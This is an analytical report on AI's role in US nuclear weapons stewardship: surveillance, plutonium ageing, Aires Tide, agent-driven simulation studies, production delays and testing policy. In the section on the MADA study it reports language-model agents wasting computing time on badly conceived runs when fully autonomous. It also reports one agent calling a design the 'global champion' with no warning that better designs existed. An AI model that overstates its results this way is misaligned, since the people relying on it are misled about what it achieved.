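Rare defects also produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose a factory scans 10,000 parts, of which 1 percent are defective. The software catches 95 percent of the defects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound parts:

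- Of the 100 defective parts, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 sound parts, it flags 495.

If software that detects 95 percent of defects and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound parts inspected 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective, it would flag 95 defective parts and 495 sound ones. Only about one flag in six would be a real defect. If only one part in a thousand were defective, about one flag in 54 would be. An inspector therefore can't judge how reliable a flag is from the detection rate alone, without also knowing the false-alarm rate and roughly how common the defect is.

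One real defect in six flags may still be a good result. Inspectors would recheck 590 parts instead of 10,000, which is worthwhile if missing a defect is worse than doing about six rechecks. That condition seems easy to meet in a factory, where a recheck might mean another look through a microscope. In stockpile surveillance, however, a recheck can mean cutting open a part that cannot go back into the stockpile, or starting an investigation that takes specialists years. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to dismiss the software's warnings, including the correct ones.

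The five missed defects are a harder problem. Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer in charge of the ceramics project, told Sandia National Laboratories that if AI misses a defect, "the operator will catch it". Operators can do that only if they examine the whole image of every part, including the 9,410 that the software passed in this example. If they look only at the highlighted places, they work much faster but miss the five defects. Sandia could test whether operators catch what the software misses by slipping parts with known flaws into their normal work.

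A missed defect also does more harm in surveillance than in a factory, where it lets one bad part through, because each warhead in the sample stands for many others. Suppose 50 warheads out of 500 share a defect, and a sample of 22 contains two of them. If the software's misses were independent, it would overlook both only once in 400 times. But if the training data lacked that kind of defect, the software could miss it both times. The laboratory would then report 22 clean warheads, and the standard calculation would give 90 percent confidence that no more than a tenth of the stockpile is defective.

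### Ageing with and without warning

Software is most likely to detect defects in parts that age gradually. *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, a 2012 Sandia paper, covers devices that lie dormant until they are used once, such as airbags and missiles. If engineers can measure a quantity that declines with age, and the margin is large enough, testing five units can give 90 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of all units fall short. If engineers can only test whether each unit works, testing 50 gives about 60 percent confidence in the same conclusion.

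Other defects give no such warning. In the paper's example, tiny voids grow inside the metal of a circuit. The circuit conducts normally until the voids cut the path, then fails completely. A model that forecasts from past readings of the current would predict success up to the last day. The paper reports that for some complex devices, sudden failures like this have been far more common than gradual loss of margin.

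The division depends partly on what engineers measure, though. They might have predicted the voids if they had measured something other than current. Machine learning could help by searching many measurements for one that changes before the failure. It would need data on that quantity at several ages, and measurements consistent enough that the effect of a new testing machine is not mistaken for ageing.

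Plutonium appears to age gradually. Its atoms decay and damage the metal around them, though some of the damage repairs itself. Most US plutonium pits are at least 30 years old, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. Before 2010, tests of plutonium of that age found no decline in the properties that matter to a weapon, but some effects have appeared since. JASON concluded in March 2026 that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes do not cast doubt on current performance.

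Forecasting when a pit will have lost too much margin is harder, and that point differs between types of weapon. JASON estimated in 2006 that most types had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). Scientists first made plutonium in the 1940s, so they have no 100-year-old sample to check this against and must extrapolate or age samples artificially.

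Research on reactor materials shows the limits of artificial ageing. Morgan, Pilania and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning in nuclear materials research*, explain that beams of charged particles can quickly reproduce decades of reactor damage, but they leave the material less time to recover and usually damage only a very thin layer. A model trained on such tests may therefore predict reactor damage badly even if it predicts the test results well. Plutonium is damaged from within, so these exact errors do not apply to it. Speeding up its ageing probably causes a similar problem, though, because the result depends on the balance between damage and healing. Morgan and colleagues are still optimistic about machine learning, which can handle many interacting causes, while older models often follow only one or two.

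The Venado supercomputer is the only computer running AI that has been publicly linked to research on plutonium ageing, and NNSA (2025) announced its ageing studies as future work. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that the studies were already happening, but it was summarising the same announcement, so it is weak evidence that they had begun. Venado can also run ordinary simulations, so the plutonium research may use the OpenAI language models a great deal or hardly at all.

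A model that exaggerated pit ageing would strengthen the case for rushing projects such as the new pit factory in South Carolina, for which NNSA's working cost estimate is $25 billion, according to Liang. If the model understated ageing, the United States could be left without replacement pits when it needed them.

### Maintaining machines instead of warheads

NNSA is introducing AI for predictive maintenance, but on its own machines, to support their upkeep and reduce operators' work, according to its chief information officer, James Wolff (GovCIO Media & Research's *NNSA Eyes Human-Machine Teaming to Boost Mission Efficiency*). According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging*, the US Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintenance data that it now keeps in about 60 disconnected systems, but the project covers its Minuteman III missiles and not their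 warheads.

Success at predicting when machines will break would be only modest evidence that machine learning can find defects and ageing in warheads. A factory pump runs every day, and its vibration or temperature may change before it breaks. When it breaks, staff learn whether the prediction was right, and the model gains another example. A warhead sits idle for decades and supplies almost no examples of failure.

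Sensors inside stored warheads would narrow this difference. Ahrens and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the laboratories were developing ways to monitor components in place. If NNSA fitted such sensors to every warhead, software could monitor the whole stockpile, and the limits of sampling would apply only to what the sensors did not measure. A humidity sensor, for example, might warn of corrosion but would not reveal a cracked joint in a dry circuit.

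## How much AI speeds up warhead design and production

NNSA has published no detection rates for AI in surveillance, but it has published figures for its use in design. In June 2026 it announced that its laboratories had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a flight-test vehicle called Aires Tide seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than "traditional manufacturing" (NNSA, 2026). The laboratories clearly worked fast, but the published dates suggest a factor nearer five than seven, and nobody has separated AI's contribution from that of 3D printing. A whole warhead programme is unlikely to speed up nearly as much, because design is only part of the work and some of NNSA's longest recent delays have come from building factories.

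### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is an 11-foot metal cone whose instruments measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target, but it is not itself a warhead. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI tools to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections. AI also helped them improve how the vehicle copes with heat and stress. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory contributed AI for optimising the payload, as well as conventional modelling.

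Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. Engineers normally set up each version of a design by hand, simulate it and check the result. The Sandia project connected an AI model to the simulation programs. For example, an engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat in flight. The AI would run some simulations, compare the results and present several options for the engineer to consider.

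SIGNAL Media identifies the AI as "OpenAI Version 3", probably the o3 model that Los Alamos runs on Venado. The language model selected which cases to run, and ordinary simulation codes on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, calculated heat flow and vibration. The results therefore carry any errors in those codes.

People set the requirements, chose among the options, connected the AI to the codes, and assembled and flew the vehicles. Turner said the AI freed engineers from spending 99 percent of their time setting up simulations. The figure is surely not literal, but it is believable that the AI reduced their setup time.

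The other half of the method was additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. The laboratories had found that companies could not print the fuselage at the size and speed they needed. A plant in New Mexico printed the final version from a heat-resistant nickel alloy, using a laser to fuse metal powder layer by layer. Workers printed the cone as seven nested pieces, then separated and reassembled them. Printing the pieces together instead of one at a time saved a lot of time and money, and the whole structure took less than six days. None of these savings obviously depended on AI.

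In May 2026 researchers released two smaller versions of the cone from a hydrogen balloon about 32,000 feet above Utah and recovered one. Sandia National Laboratories says the vehicle it dropped on 19 May was half-scale. NNSA calls both flights successful. Neither laboratory staff nor NNSA has reported a flight of the full-sized cone.

The drops could test whether the vehicle fell steadily and whether its instruments recorded shock and vibration, but not whether the structure that AI helped to design would survive the heat of re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet (about 9,750 metres) would reach only √(2 × 9.8 × 9,750), or about 440 metres per second. A warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second and gets far hotter.

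### What "seven times faster" measures

Sandia National Laboratories gives the most useful schedule. Between October 2025 and March 2026, its researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles from scratch in five months, work that normally takes about two years. That is about 4.8 times faster. A sevenfold speedup would require either finishing in about three and a half months or a normal time of almost three years.

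If the project is counted as ending with the May flights, it took about seven months and was only 3.4 times faster than the usual two years, assuming those two years also include a flight test.

NNSA may have left design out of its comparison, since its stated baseline is traditional manufacturing. A six-day print, for example, would be seven times faster than six weeks of conventional machining. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, likewise said the laboratories were producing the vehicles "in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". If both figures cover only making the vehicle, they are mostly evidence about 3D printing.

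The cost figure also depends on which expenses accountants included. Suppose a conventional vehicle costs $15 million and each printed one costs $1 million in metal, machine time and assembly, a ratio of 15. If the project produced a single vehicle and also used $4 million of staff time and supercomputing that NNSA had already paid for, including that $4 million lowers the ratio to 3. These numbers are invented, and the real ones might be more favorable to NNSA. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratories have data for comparing cost and time, but neither the article nor NNSA's announcement includes them.

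Besides using AI, the project had a new printer, a new arrangement of parts and the attention of NNSA's leaders. A fair test of the AI would give two teams the same requirements and printer but let only one use the model. Until someone runs that test, a factor of about five is a reasonable estimate for the combined effect, and AI could account for most of it or only a little.

A demonstrator is also easier to make than a product. Sandia states that it created Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, not for production. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team had already put AI-embedded design "into production", but this can only mean that they had used it to make something. Unlike warhead makers, the team did not have to show that the hundredth unit would match the first, or that either would still work after 30 years in storage.

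NNSA calls Aires Tide the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission, but the project began the month before President Trump ordered the mission. The laboratories evidently already had the computers, the model and the idea. Turner said their difficulty was getting sites in different places to communicate and share design files. AI did not remove that problem, and a real warhead involves many more parts and suppliers than a printed cone.

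### Agents that run 1,800 simulations

Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) give a much more detailed account of AI in design in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*. Most of them work at Livermore, and the others at Sandia and Los Alamos. Their system, MADA, uses several language-model agents to repeatedly propose a design, simulate it and choose what to try next. They tested it on fluid problems from fusion research. When a shock wave hits an uneven boundary between two materials, or a heavy fluid pushes into a lighter one, small bumps can grow and mix the materials, which can prevent ignition in a fusion capsule.

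A scientist describes in ordinary language the goal, the quantities that may vary and their limits. One agent draws the shape and divides it into the small cells that a simulation needs. Another prepares the simulations, sends them to the supercomputer and tracks which have finished or failed. A third scores and ranks the designs, then proposes the next batch. The scientist can review the results and change direction at any point.

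An earlier version used an open-source model that the team had trained further on the manual for one of Livermore's codes. It took a hand-drawn capsule and a written request, prepared the simulation files and ran thousands of variations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme paid for the work. For the 2026 study, the team used OpenAI's models without extra training and supplied specialist knowledge through instructions, documentation and tools.

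In the first trial, the agents looked for a starting condition that would keep a boundary smooth while pushing it forward quickly. They ran 20 simulations spread across four settings, then 20 more around the best result. The score, where lower is better, improved from 4.1 to 3.7, or about 10 percent. The job took 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues did not time an expert, but they estimate that one would typically need days to do the same work, because they would have to write scripts, watch the jobs and extract results by hand. The simulations ran no faster, so all the time saved was human time between runs.

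For the second trial, the team replaced the simulation with a surrogate that colleagues had trained on 1,024 full simulations. It gave an answer in about 10 milliseconds instead of 30 minutes. In all five attempts to minimize the bumps' growth, the agents found the best available answer within 40 evaluations, while many of 100 runs of a standard mathematical search got stuck at worse answers. This is a good result, but the problem was fairly easy. A physicist could guess the answer, because a boundary that starts flat has no bumps to grow.

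The agents did worse when the task was to make the bumps grow as much as possible. All five attempts settled on a score of 277, though some of the standard searches found a better one. One agent called its design the "global champion", and its explanation gave no warning that a better design existed. The standard searches exposed the mistake, but repeating the agents' search would not have, because all five attempts agreed.

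The third trial was the largest. The agents varied ten quantities in a simulation of a heavy fluid pushing into a lighter one, with the aim of keeping the two from mixing. Eight of the quantities could take any value in a range, and the other two set the pattern of the initial bumps. After 200 runs, the agents found that the two best designs had different patterns. They proposed refining each design and swapping the patterns between them to test whether the good scores came from the pattern or from the other settings. People approved each follow-up study before it started.

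| Study | Runs | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 200 | 0.0244 |
| Refine the leading design | 1,000 | 0.0202 |
| Leading design's settings, runner-up's pattern | 120 | 0.0329 |
| Refine the runner-up | 420 | 0.0204 |
| Runner-up's settings, leading design's pattern | 60 | 0.0179 |

The best design came from the smallest study, and its score was 27 percent lower than the best in the first sweep. The agents would have missed it if they had refined only the early leader. Proposing the swap was sensible scientific reasoning. But the agents also used 1,000 runs on a less productive study, and Menon and colleagues did not give the same 1,800 runs to a conventional search program, which might have found the same design or a better one.

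### What went wrong, and what the study leaves open

When the team first let the agents work entirely on their own, the agents wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. Requiring approval before steps that needed a lot of computing fixed much of this. Menon and colleagues conclude that limited autonomy is more useful than full autonomy, at least with the models they used, which were o3 in the first two trials and GPT-5.4 in the third. Newer models may need less supervision.

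They found that agents made fewer errors when each tool did one narrow job, such as submitting a set of simulations, and when the software rejected impossible values before a run began. Passing work from one agent to another caused delays and sometimes risked misunderstandings. The main work in building the system was writing the software that connects the agents to existing codes. A laboratory does this once per code and can then reuse the connection, so the second project should take less work than the first.

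The study is good evidence that agents can take over much of the routine work in a large set of simulations, including with a code that Livermore uses for research. It is not direct evidence about warheads, because the problems concerned simplified fluids and each had a single score that people had defined in advance. A warhead designer has to balance safety, weight, lifetime and ease of manufacture, and may not be able to say how much of one is worth giving up for another. The simulations in the third trial also took only 10 to 15 minutes each. If a run takes days, 1,800 of them may take too much computing time, however well an agent manages the queue.

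Nobody built or tested any of the designs either, although the team did confirm the surrogate's results in the second trial with full simulations.

### How much a faster design shortens a programme

Suppose a warhead programme takes ten years, including two for design. If AI makes design seven times faster, that stage takes about 0.3 years and the whole programme takes 8.3. The programme is then about 1.2 times faster.

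More generally, if a stage makes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. With f = 0.2 and s = 7, this gives 1.21. Even instant design would give only 1.25, because the other eight years would remain.

The example understates how much time AI could save, because design work continues after production begins. If a factory finds that it cannot make a part reliably, engineers have to change the part and recheck it. If this happens four times and takes three months each time, the eight years include another year of design work, and a sevenfold speedup would save about ten months of it. Using AI to shorten testing or certification could save still more time.

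It is too optimistic in another way, because stages overlap, and finishing one early doesn't help if the next has to wait for something else. NNSA gave Congress an example in April 2026. In September 2025 it had completed the first production unit of a major nuclear component for the W80-4, a cruise-missile warhead, 18 months ahead of schedule. This makes a delay to the warhead less likely, but the first complete one was still due in 2027, as planned.

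In the same testimony, NNSA reported completing the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, almost a year early. NNSA does not credit AI for either achievement in that passage. OpenAI's model cannot be the explanation, since its weights reached Los Alamos only in May 2025, according to Vox. Older forms of machine learning may have helped, but NNSA evidently beat its schedules without the tools it now promotes.

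### Factories and materials

NNSA's factories are the most visible obstacle. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reviews 28 major construction projects, expected to cost more than $30 billion in total. By June 2025, the 16 projects with approved budgets and schedules were a combined $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years behind schedule, up from $2.1 billion and nine years in GAO's 2023 report.

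The 30-year total combines the delays to all sixteen projects. Two buildings at the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee account for about 40 percent of it, or 12 years, which fits the six-year delay reported in Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023*. The other fourteen projects average about 1.3 years each. If the warhead had to wait for the building, an average delay could use up most of the 1.7 years saved in the example above, and a delay like the one in Tennessee would be more than three times as long as the saving.

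Warheads do not always have to wait for new facilities. The W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles, currently depends on the old uranium building that the new facility will replace. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the delay has not yet significantly harmed the W87-1 programme, but further delay would prolong its reliance on an inefficient building that does not meet modern safety standards. The department now expects the new facility to cost $10.35 billion and to be complete in January 2032. It says work has kept to the revised schedule since December 2024.

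The causes of the overrun show where AI might help and where it probably would not. The department blames late equipment, scarce workers, inflation and the pandemic. A language model can't do much about late deliveries. The department also blames optimistic planning and a failure to update forecasts as trends appeared, and software might well have spotted those trends sooner. But managers drew so heavily on reserve funds, and changed their plans so often, that the usual measures did not show how badly the project was going. A model trained on those measures could have missed the problems too.

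Plutonium work has a similar weakness. GAO recommended in 2020 that NNSA produce a single master schedule for all the activities needed to make plutonium cores, and Breaking Defense reports that the agency has still not done so. An AI planning tool would need much the same information as that schedule.

Testing a new manufacturing process can take years even after a prototype works. At the Uranium Processing Facility, NNSA intends to cast parts in microwave furnaces. Reviewers concluded in July 2017 that a full-scale prototype had worked in realistic conditions. In fiscal year 2026 the programme still planned environmental, ageing and compatibility tests on the parts, as well as computer modelling of the furnace. Faster modelling might reduce the number of trial castings, but it does much less to shorten tests of how parts change over time.

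Williams writes that the weapons complex increasingly uses 3D printing to make components for the stockpile. Printing lets engineers change a part's shape without making new tools, which helps when a design keeps changing. But a printed part can differ from a machined one of the same shape, so inspectors have to confirm that it is sound and specialists that it will last. Livermore's camera system, which measures parts as they print, could shorten the inspection. Even so, the six days of printing may be a small part of the time needed before the part can go into a warhead.

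Some shortages arise before manufacturing begins. The Department of Energy has to restore its supply of high-purity depleted uranium before the current stock runs out. It is also adding X-ray equipment in Tennessee to prevent a bottleneck it expects, and replacing some production methods that workers have not used for more than 30 years. AI may help specialists recover old knowledge from documents or find substitutes for scarce materials, but each substitute would need its own tests.

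### The programme for rapid new weapons

NNSA is also reorganising to work faster. Its 2027 budget request includes a new programme, Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, which combines four existing activities in design, prototyping and accelerated testing. The agency asked for $499 million, according to Liang, compared with $305 million for the same offices the year before. Congress had told NNSA in the fiscal year 2026 defence act to set up a rapid-capabilities programme. NNSA has also created a separate team from across its sites to develop prototypes quickly and prepare for fast production.

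The programme is supposed to develop a concept until the people who run warhead production can take it over. The Nuclear Weapons Council decides which concepts go forward. If this works, it could save time even without AI, because some of the risky testing would happen before a formal warhead programme begins.

The weapons may be among three concepts covered by a separate $100 million line for future programmes in the budget request. One is an air-delivered system that Liang thinks is probably a modern bomb for destroying buried targets. The other two may match studies already under way in the rapid-capabilities office, one on a possible new warhead called the WXX and one on a future warhead for submarines. These are early studies, and the United States may build none of the weapons.

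Congress may want to go further than NNSA on new weapons while spending less overall. A draft Senate spending bill of November 2026 would raise funding for future programmes to $123 million and add $77 million for an item called the B94, which NNSA did not request, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate Armed Services Committee defence bill would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons. But the Senate spending bill would give NNSA's weapons account 15 percent less than NNSA requested, and a House committee's bill would give it 20 percent less. Congress had enacted none of these bills by 2 December 2026.

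The budget overview describes the new programme's work as design, prototyping and testing, and does not mention AI or connect Aires Tide to the programme. Williams describes AI as the chief technology for making the weapons complex more responsive, and the programme may well use AI tools, because the same laboratories do the work, but the published case for it does not depend on them. Congress may soon learn more, because the Senate Armed Services Committee has told NNSA to brief lawmakers on its use of AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship, and has asked GAO to review the agency's digital engineering.

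After a successful prototype, factories would still have to produce the weapon. NNSA is already running seven warhead modernisation programmes, and the law requires it to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year, which it hopes to achieve as close to 2030 as possible. The plan is for 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 in South Carolina. The agency has studied raising those numbers to 80 and 125, and the House has passed a bill that would require at least 180 a year in total by 2050. However quickly it was designed, a new weapon that needs newly made cores would compete for them with warheads already waiting to be produced.

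## Whether AI makes nuclear explosive testing less likely

AI could reduce or increase the pressure for a nuclear explosive test, but no public evidence shows that it has influenced US testing policy. Senior officials say they do not need an explosive test to know that the warheads work, and the debate over testing since October 2025 has been largely about whether Russia and China are testing.

### US policy since October 2025

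On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was hard to interpret. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. A few days later, energy secretary Chris Wright said the tests would be "noncritical explosions" and not nuclear ones (The Nightly, *Donald Trump’s nuclear test plan won’t include explosions, Energy Secretary confirms*). One official told CNN that Trump seemed to want more missile tests. Another source said nobody had explained the order to the agency's staff, who had no plans under way for a nuclear explosion.

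Officials have since denied any technical need for a test while keeping the possibility open. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest annual finding that the warheads are safe and reliable without a test. Two days earlier, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, had told senators that the administration was still working out how to carry out Trump's order. Navy Times (2026) reported that he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions.

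Wright made the same distinction in May, in the hearing transcribed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026). He said "there is not a need for explosive testing" to assure reliability, but the President might have "other reasons" for a test. Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, had said at his confirmation hearing that he "would not advise testing". At the May hearing, he supported Wright's technical answer but added that testing was also a geopolitical and political question, and that those aspects were for the President to decide.

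NNSA's 2027 budget request has no line for nuclear testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). This is limited evidence of restraint because NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010 and pays for it through other programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Current policy requires the agency to be able to explode a warhead from the existing stockpile, with limited instruments, within 36 months of an order. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41* gives six to ten months for a simple test, but Paul Dickman, a retired policy specialist from Argonne National Laboratory, said that a return to testing could take years and would need expertise the government has lost, according to AIP.

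By early December 2026 the United States had neither announced a test nor ruled one out. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The test-ban treaty and the accusations

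The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has 188 signatures but is not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Navy Times reports that the United States, Russia and China are still obliged to uphold the treaty because they signed it.

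The treaty bans "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind", in the State Department's words. This zero-yield standard allows subcritical experiments but forbids even a tiny nuclear explosion. The United States accuses both Russia and China of violating it. It alleges that China exploded a very small device in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and "decoupled" it from the surrounding rock, which weakens the seismic signal. Williams went further in testimony in April 2026, citing State Department reports that China had carried out multiple explosive tests and tried to hide them.

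Both governments deny the accusations. China called the accusation about 2020 "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for new US tests (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). Seismic data on the event are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed either accusation (Arms Control Association 2026, *The CTBT at 30*). In September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, without a warhead, to improve its ability to detect such tests (NNSA 2026).

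Russia says it still observes its moratorium on testing. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, in remarks carried by the state outlet RT (*Захарова*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported a Kremlin warning that Russia will test if the United States does. If the warning is sincere, more tests would probably follow a US one.

### How better models could reduce the need for a test

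US law gives NNSA a reason to seek ways to make nuclear explosive testing less likely. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile management program* (2025) makes it an objective of the programme to "further reduce the likelihood of the resumption of underground nuclear weapons testing". Any change to the stockpile must also be "well understood" and certifiable without such testing. Congress enacted this wording in December 2025, seven weeks after Trump's order. It binds the Secretary of Energy in managing the warheads but does not forbid the President from ordering a test.

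Supporters of the present system argue that science has already made tests unnecessary. At the May hearing, Senator Jack Reed credited the laboratories with 25 consecutive years of finding no technical need for a test. Wright said at the same hearing that AI would probably lead to "more robust designs" that are cheaper and easier to make. He did not connect this to testing, but such designs could plausibly make it less likely, because a more robust warhead has more margin and specialists would have less reason to doubt it.

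In an invented example, a part has a margin of 6 and two independent sources of uncertainty. Running too few simulations to cover all the small differences between manufactured parts contributes an uncertainty of 4, and a poorly measured physical effect contributes 3. The total uncertainty is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 6/5 = 1.2, which is low enough to worry people.

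A fast and accurate surrogate allows far more runs and might cut the first source from 4 points to 1. The total uncertainty would then fall to about 3.2, and the ratio would rise to 1.9. More runs cannot raise the ratio above 6/3 = 2, however, because the uncertainty from the unmeasured effect remains, and only an experiment can reduce it.

Designers could also use their better knowledge to make the part lighter. If that cut the margin from 6 to 3, the ratio would drop to about 0.95, which is worse than before they had the surrogate. Wright expects more robust designs, but in its 2023 AI strategy NNSA also hoped to trim some design margins. The effect of AI on the pressure for a test therefore depends partly on what the military asks for. AI would lower the pressure if the goal is a warhead that is easier to certify, but could raise it if the military wants the most capable warhead that the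 models predict will work.

### What experiments can supply without a nuclear explosion

Officials say subcritical experiments on real plutonium help validate computer models, according to Fox News' *Energy secretary details how government shutdown impacts US nuclear stockpile*. Scientists could also use the measurements to check a surrogate model's predictions. The United States has averaged about one such experiment a year since 1992, and NNSA wants to carry out three a year by the end of the decade. The Department of Energy is asking for money to modernise the equipment, which it uses to design and certify warheads and to assess old ones.

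These experiments cannot expose an error in how a model treats the nuclear explosion itself. Fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility partly fill this gap. Wright reported a record of 8.6 megajoules from one shot, roughly the energy in two kilograms of TNT. Reed said that the facility had "simulated underground test conditions". That is a fair description of the temperatures and pressures inside a tiny fuel capsule, but the facility does not reproduce the size of a warhead or the sequence of events in one.

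Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada told the hearing that new projects at the test site would give "far better data, experts say," than an explosive test. This is believable for questions such as how aged plutonium responds to shock, because researchers can isolate the effect and repeat the measurement. An explosive test instead shows whether one complete warhead works.

Some experts still contend that only explosive tests can verify that ageing warheads are reliable and safe, Navy Times reports. A test would reveal a fault shared by every warhead of a type if the fault were serious enough to spoil the explosion, but it is a poor way to find a fault that only some of them have. If a tenth of the warheads would fail, testing one at random would miss the problem nine times out of ten. Ordinary surveillance is much better at finding such defects.

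### How AI could add to the pressure for a test

**Unfamiliar designs.** Some analysts worry that new warhead designs could lead to demands for explosive tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. They were not writing about AI, but it is reasonable to infer that AI would make such demands more likely by finding designs further from those the United States has exploded. A part that surprises its designers is less likely to closely resemble anything in the test records. Laboratories can prevent this by limiting the search to designs near the tested ones, though they would miss some good ideas. By law, NNSA is also supposed to drop or change a design that nobody can certify without a test.

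**Missing data.** Herbert Lin points out that a model cannot supply facts nobody has observed. If learned models are weakest where old tests are few, someone may propose new tests to provide more data. One more explosion would be of little use as training data, because it would add less than 0.1 percent to the US test record, which is already far smaller than the training sets that learned models usually need. A new test could be valuable as a check on a prediction, especially for an unfamiliar design, but one correct prediction would not validate a model, as the ignition forecast showed. Someone who wanted tests for this purpose would therefore have reason to ask for a series.

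Such a series would also help rivals. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) agreed that other countries would follow the United States and have a chance to catch up. The United States has tested far more than Russia or China and has better computers. If test records are valuable for training and checking AI, which is again an inference, the United States has even more to lose from a new round of testing because it has the largest archive.

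An official might want a nuclear explosive test if, during the yearly assessment, a learned model rated a warhead's margin as barely adequate and specialists could not work out why. No public case of this is known, and it is the least convincing of these inferences, because specialists could first rerun the full simulation, open some warheads or carry out a subcritical experiment. The risk would grow if the people able to overrule the model had retired. The Pentagon has a procedure for notifying the President and Congress of an urgent problem that requires a test, without waiting for the yearly assessment.

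The present interest in testing is mainly political, and none of these arguments explains it. Trump justified his order by citing what other countries were doing. Press reports in 2020 described officials who thought a test might help in arms-control negotiations with Russia and China, and in 2024 a former Trump administration official called for testing new weapons to maintain superiority over both. Better models do not remove any of these reasons. They help preserve the technical judgement that opponents of testing rely on, as Rosen did when she pressed Wright for an answer. If AI weakened that judgement, a President who already had political reasons for a test would also have a technical reason.

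### What would show that AI had changed a decision

Another year without a US test would not be evidence that AI had prevented one. Williams told the May hearing that the weapons complex has used AI directly since 2017, and by Reed's count the laboratories had by then been finding tests unnecessary for about 15 years. Growing AI budgets and officials' praise for the tools would be equally weak evidence that AI prevents testing.

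To show that AI had averted a nuclear test, NNSA would need to identify a specific problem serious enough that a laboratory director had considered requesting a test. It would need records from the time showing that conventional simulations and experiments had not resolved the problem, and that an analysis using AI then did. It would also need an independent check of that analysis, because a model that wrongly dismissed a defect would prevent a test too.

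Evidence that AI makes testing more likely would be easier to recognise. It might be a request for a test that cited either a design found by AI or a model's warning that specialists could neither confirm nor dismiss. A test that the President ordered to match Russia or China would not count, even if the laboratories used it to check their models.

Congress may get some of this information before the public does. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked NNSA for one briefing on AI and another on readiness for an explosive test, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawmakers could use the briefings to ask which certification judgements depend on AI and what the laboratories would do if they had to stop using it. The W93 submarine warhead is a good case to ask about because NNSA already plans to certify it without an explosive test. AI would deserve credit for avoiding a test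 only if older methods could not have certified the warhead.

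## What can be established about other nuclear-armed states

Several nuclear-armed states other than the United States probably use AI in warhead work, but there appears to be no public proof that any of them does. Chinese weapons scientists publish research on machine learning, and Britain's weapons laboratory has announced that it will investigate the technique. The evidence for France and Russia is weaker, and outsiders have to piece it together from what laboratories publish, buy, advertise and build.

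### What each kind of source can prove

Scientific papers are the most detailed source. They name the researchers and their employers and explain the method, so they can prove that a weapons scientist had a technique working on a particular problem by a certain date. They rarely show whether the laboratory adopted it. Laboratories also control what their staff publish, so if papers on a topic stop appearing, the work may have ended or become secret.

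Papers can also show what specialists worry about. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found military researchers concerned that American AI could help the United States find and strike China's missiles. So many papers can establish that the concern exists, but they reveal little about how China looks after its warheads.

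Purchase records can prove that a laboratory obtained certain equipment, but most of the equipment has many uses. Engineers use graphics chips to train neural networks and also to run ordinary physics simulations. An order for software that finds cracks in CT scans would therefore be far more informative than an order for a thousand chips.

In November 2020, a simulation-software centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapons laboratory, advertised 14 kinds of technical post in Beijing. All required a doctorate, and they covered subjects such as fluid mechanics, particle transport and the properties of materials. Neither the job titles nor the required degrees mentioned AI. This is weak evidence that AI was not a hiring priority there at the time. The notice is six years old, and a physicist hired to write fluid codes can also train surrogate models.

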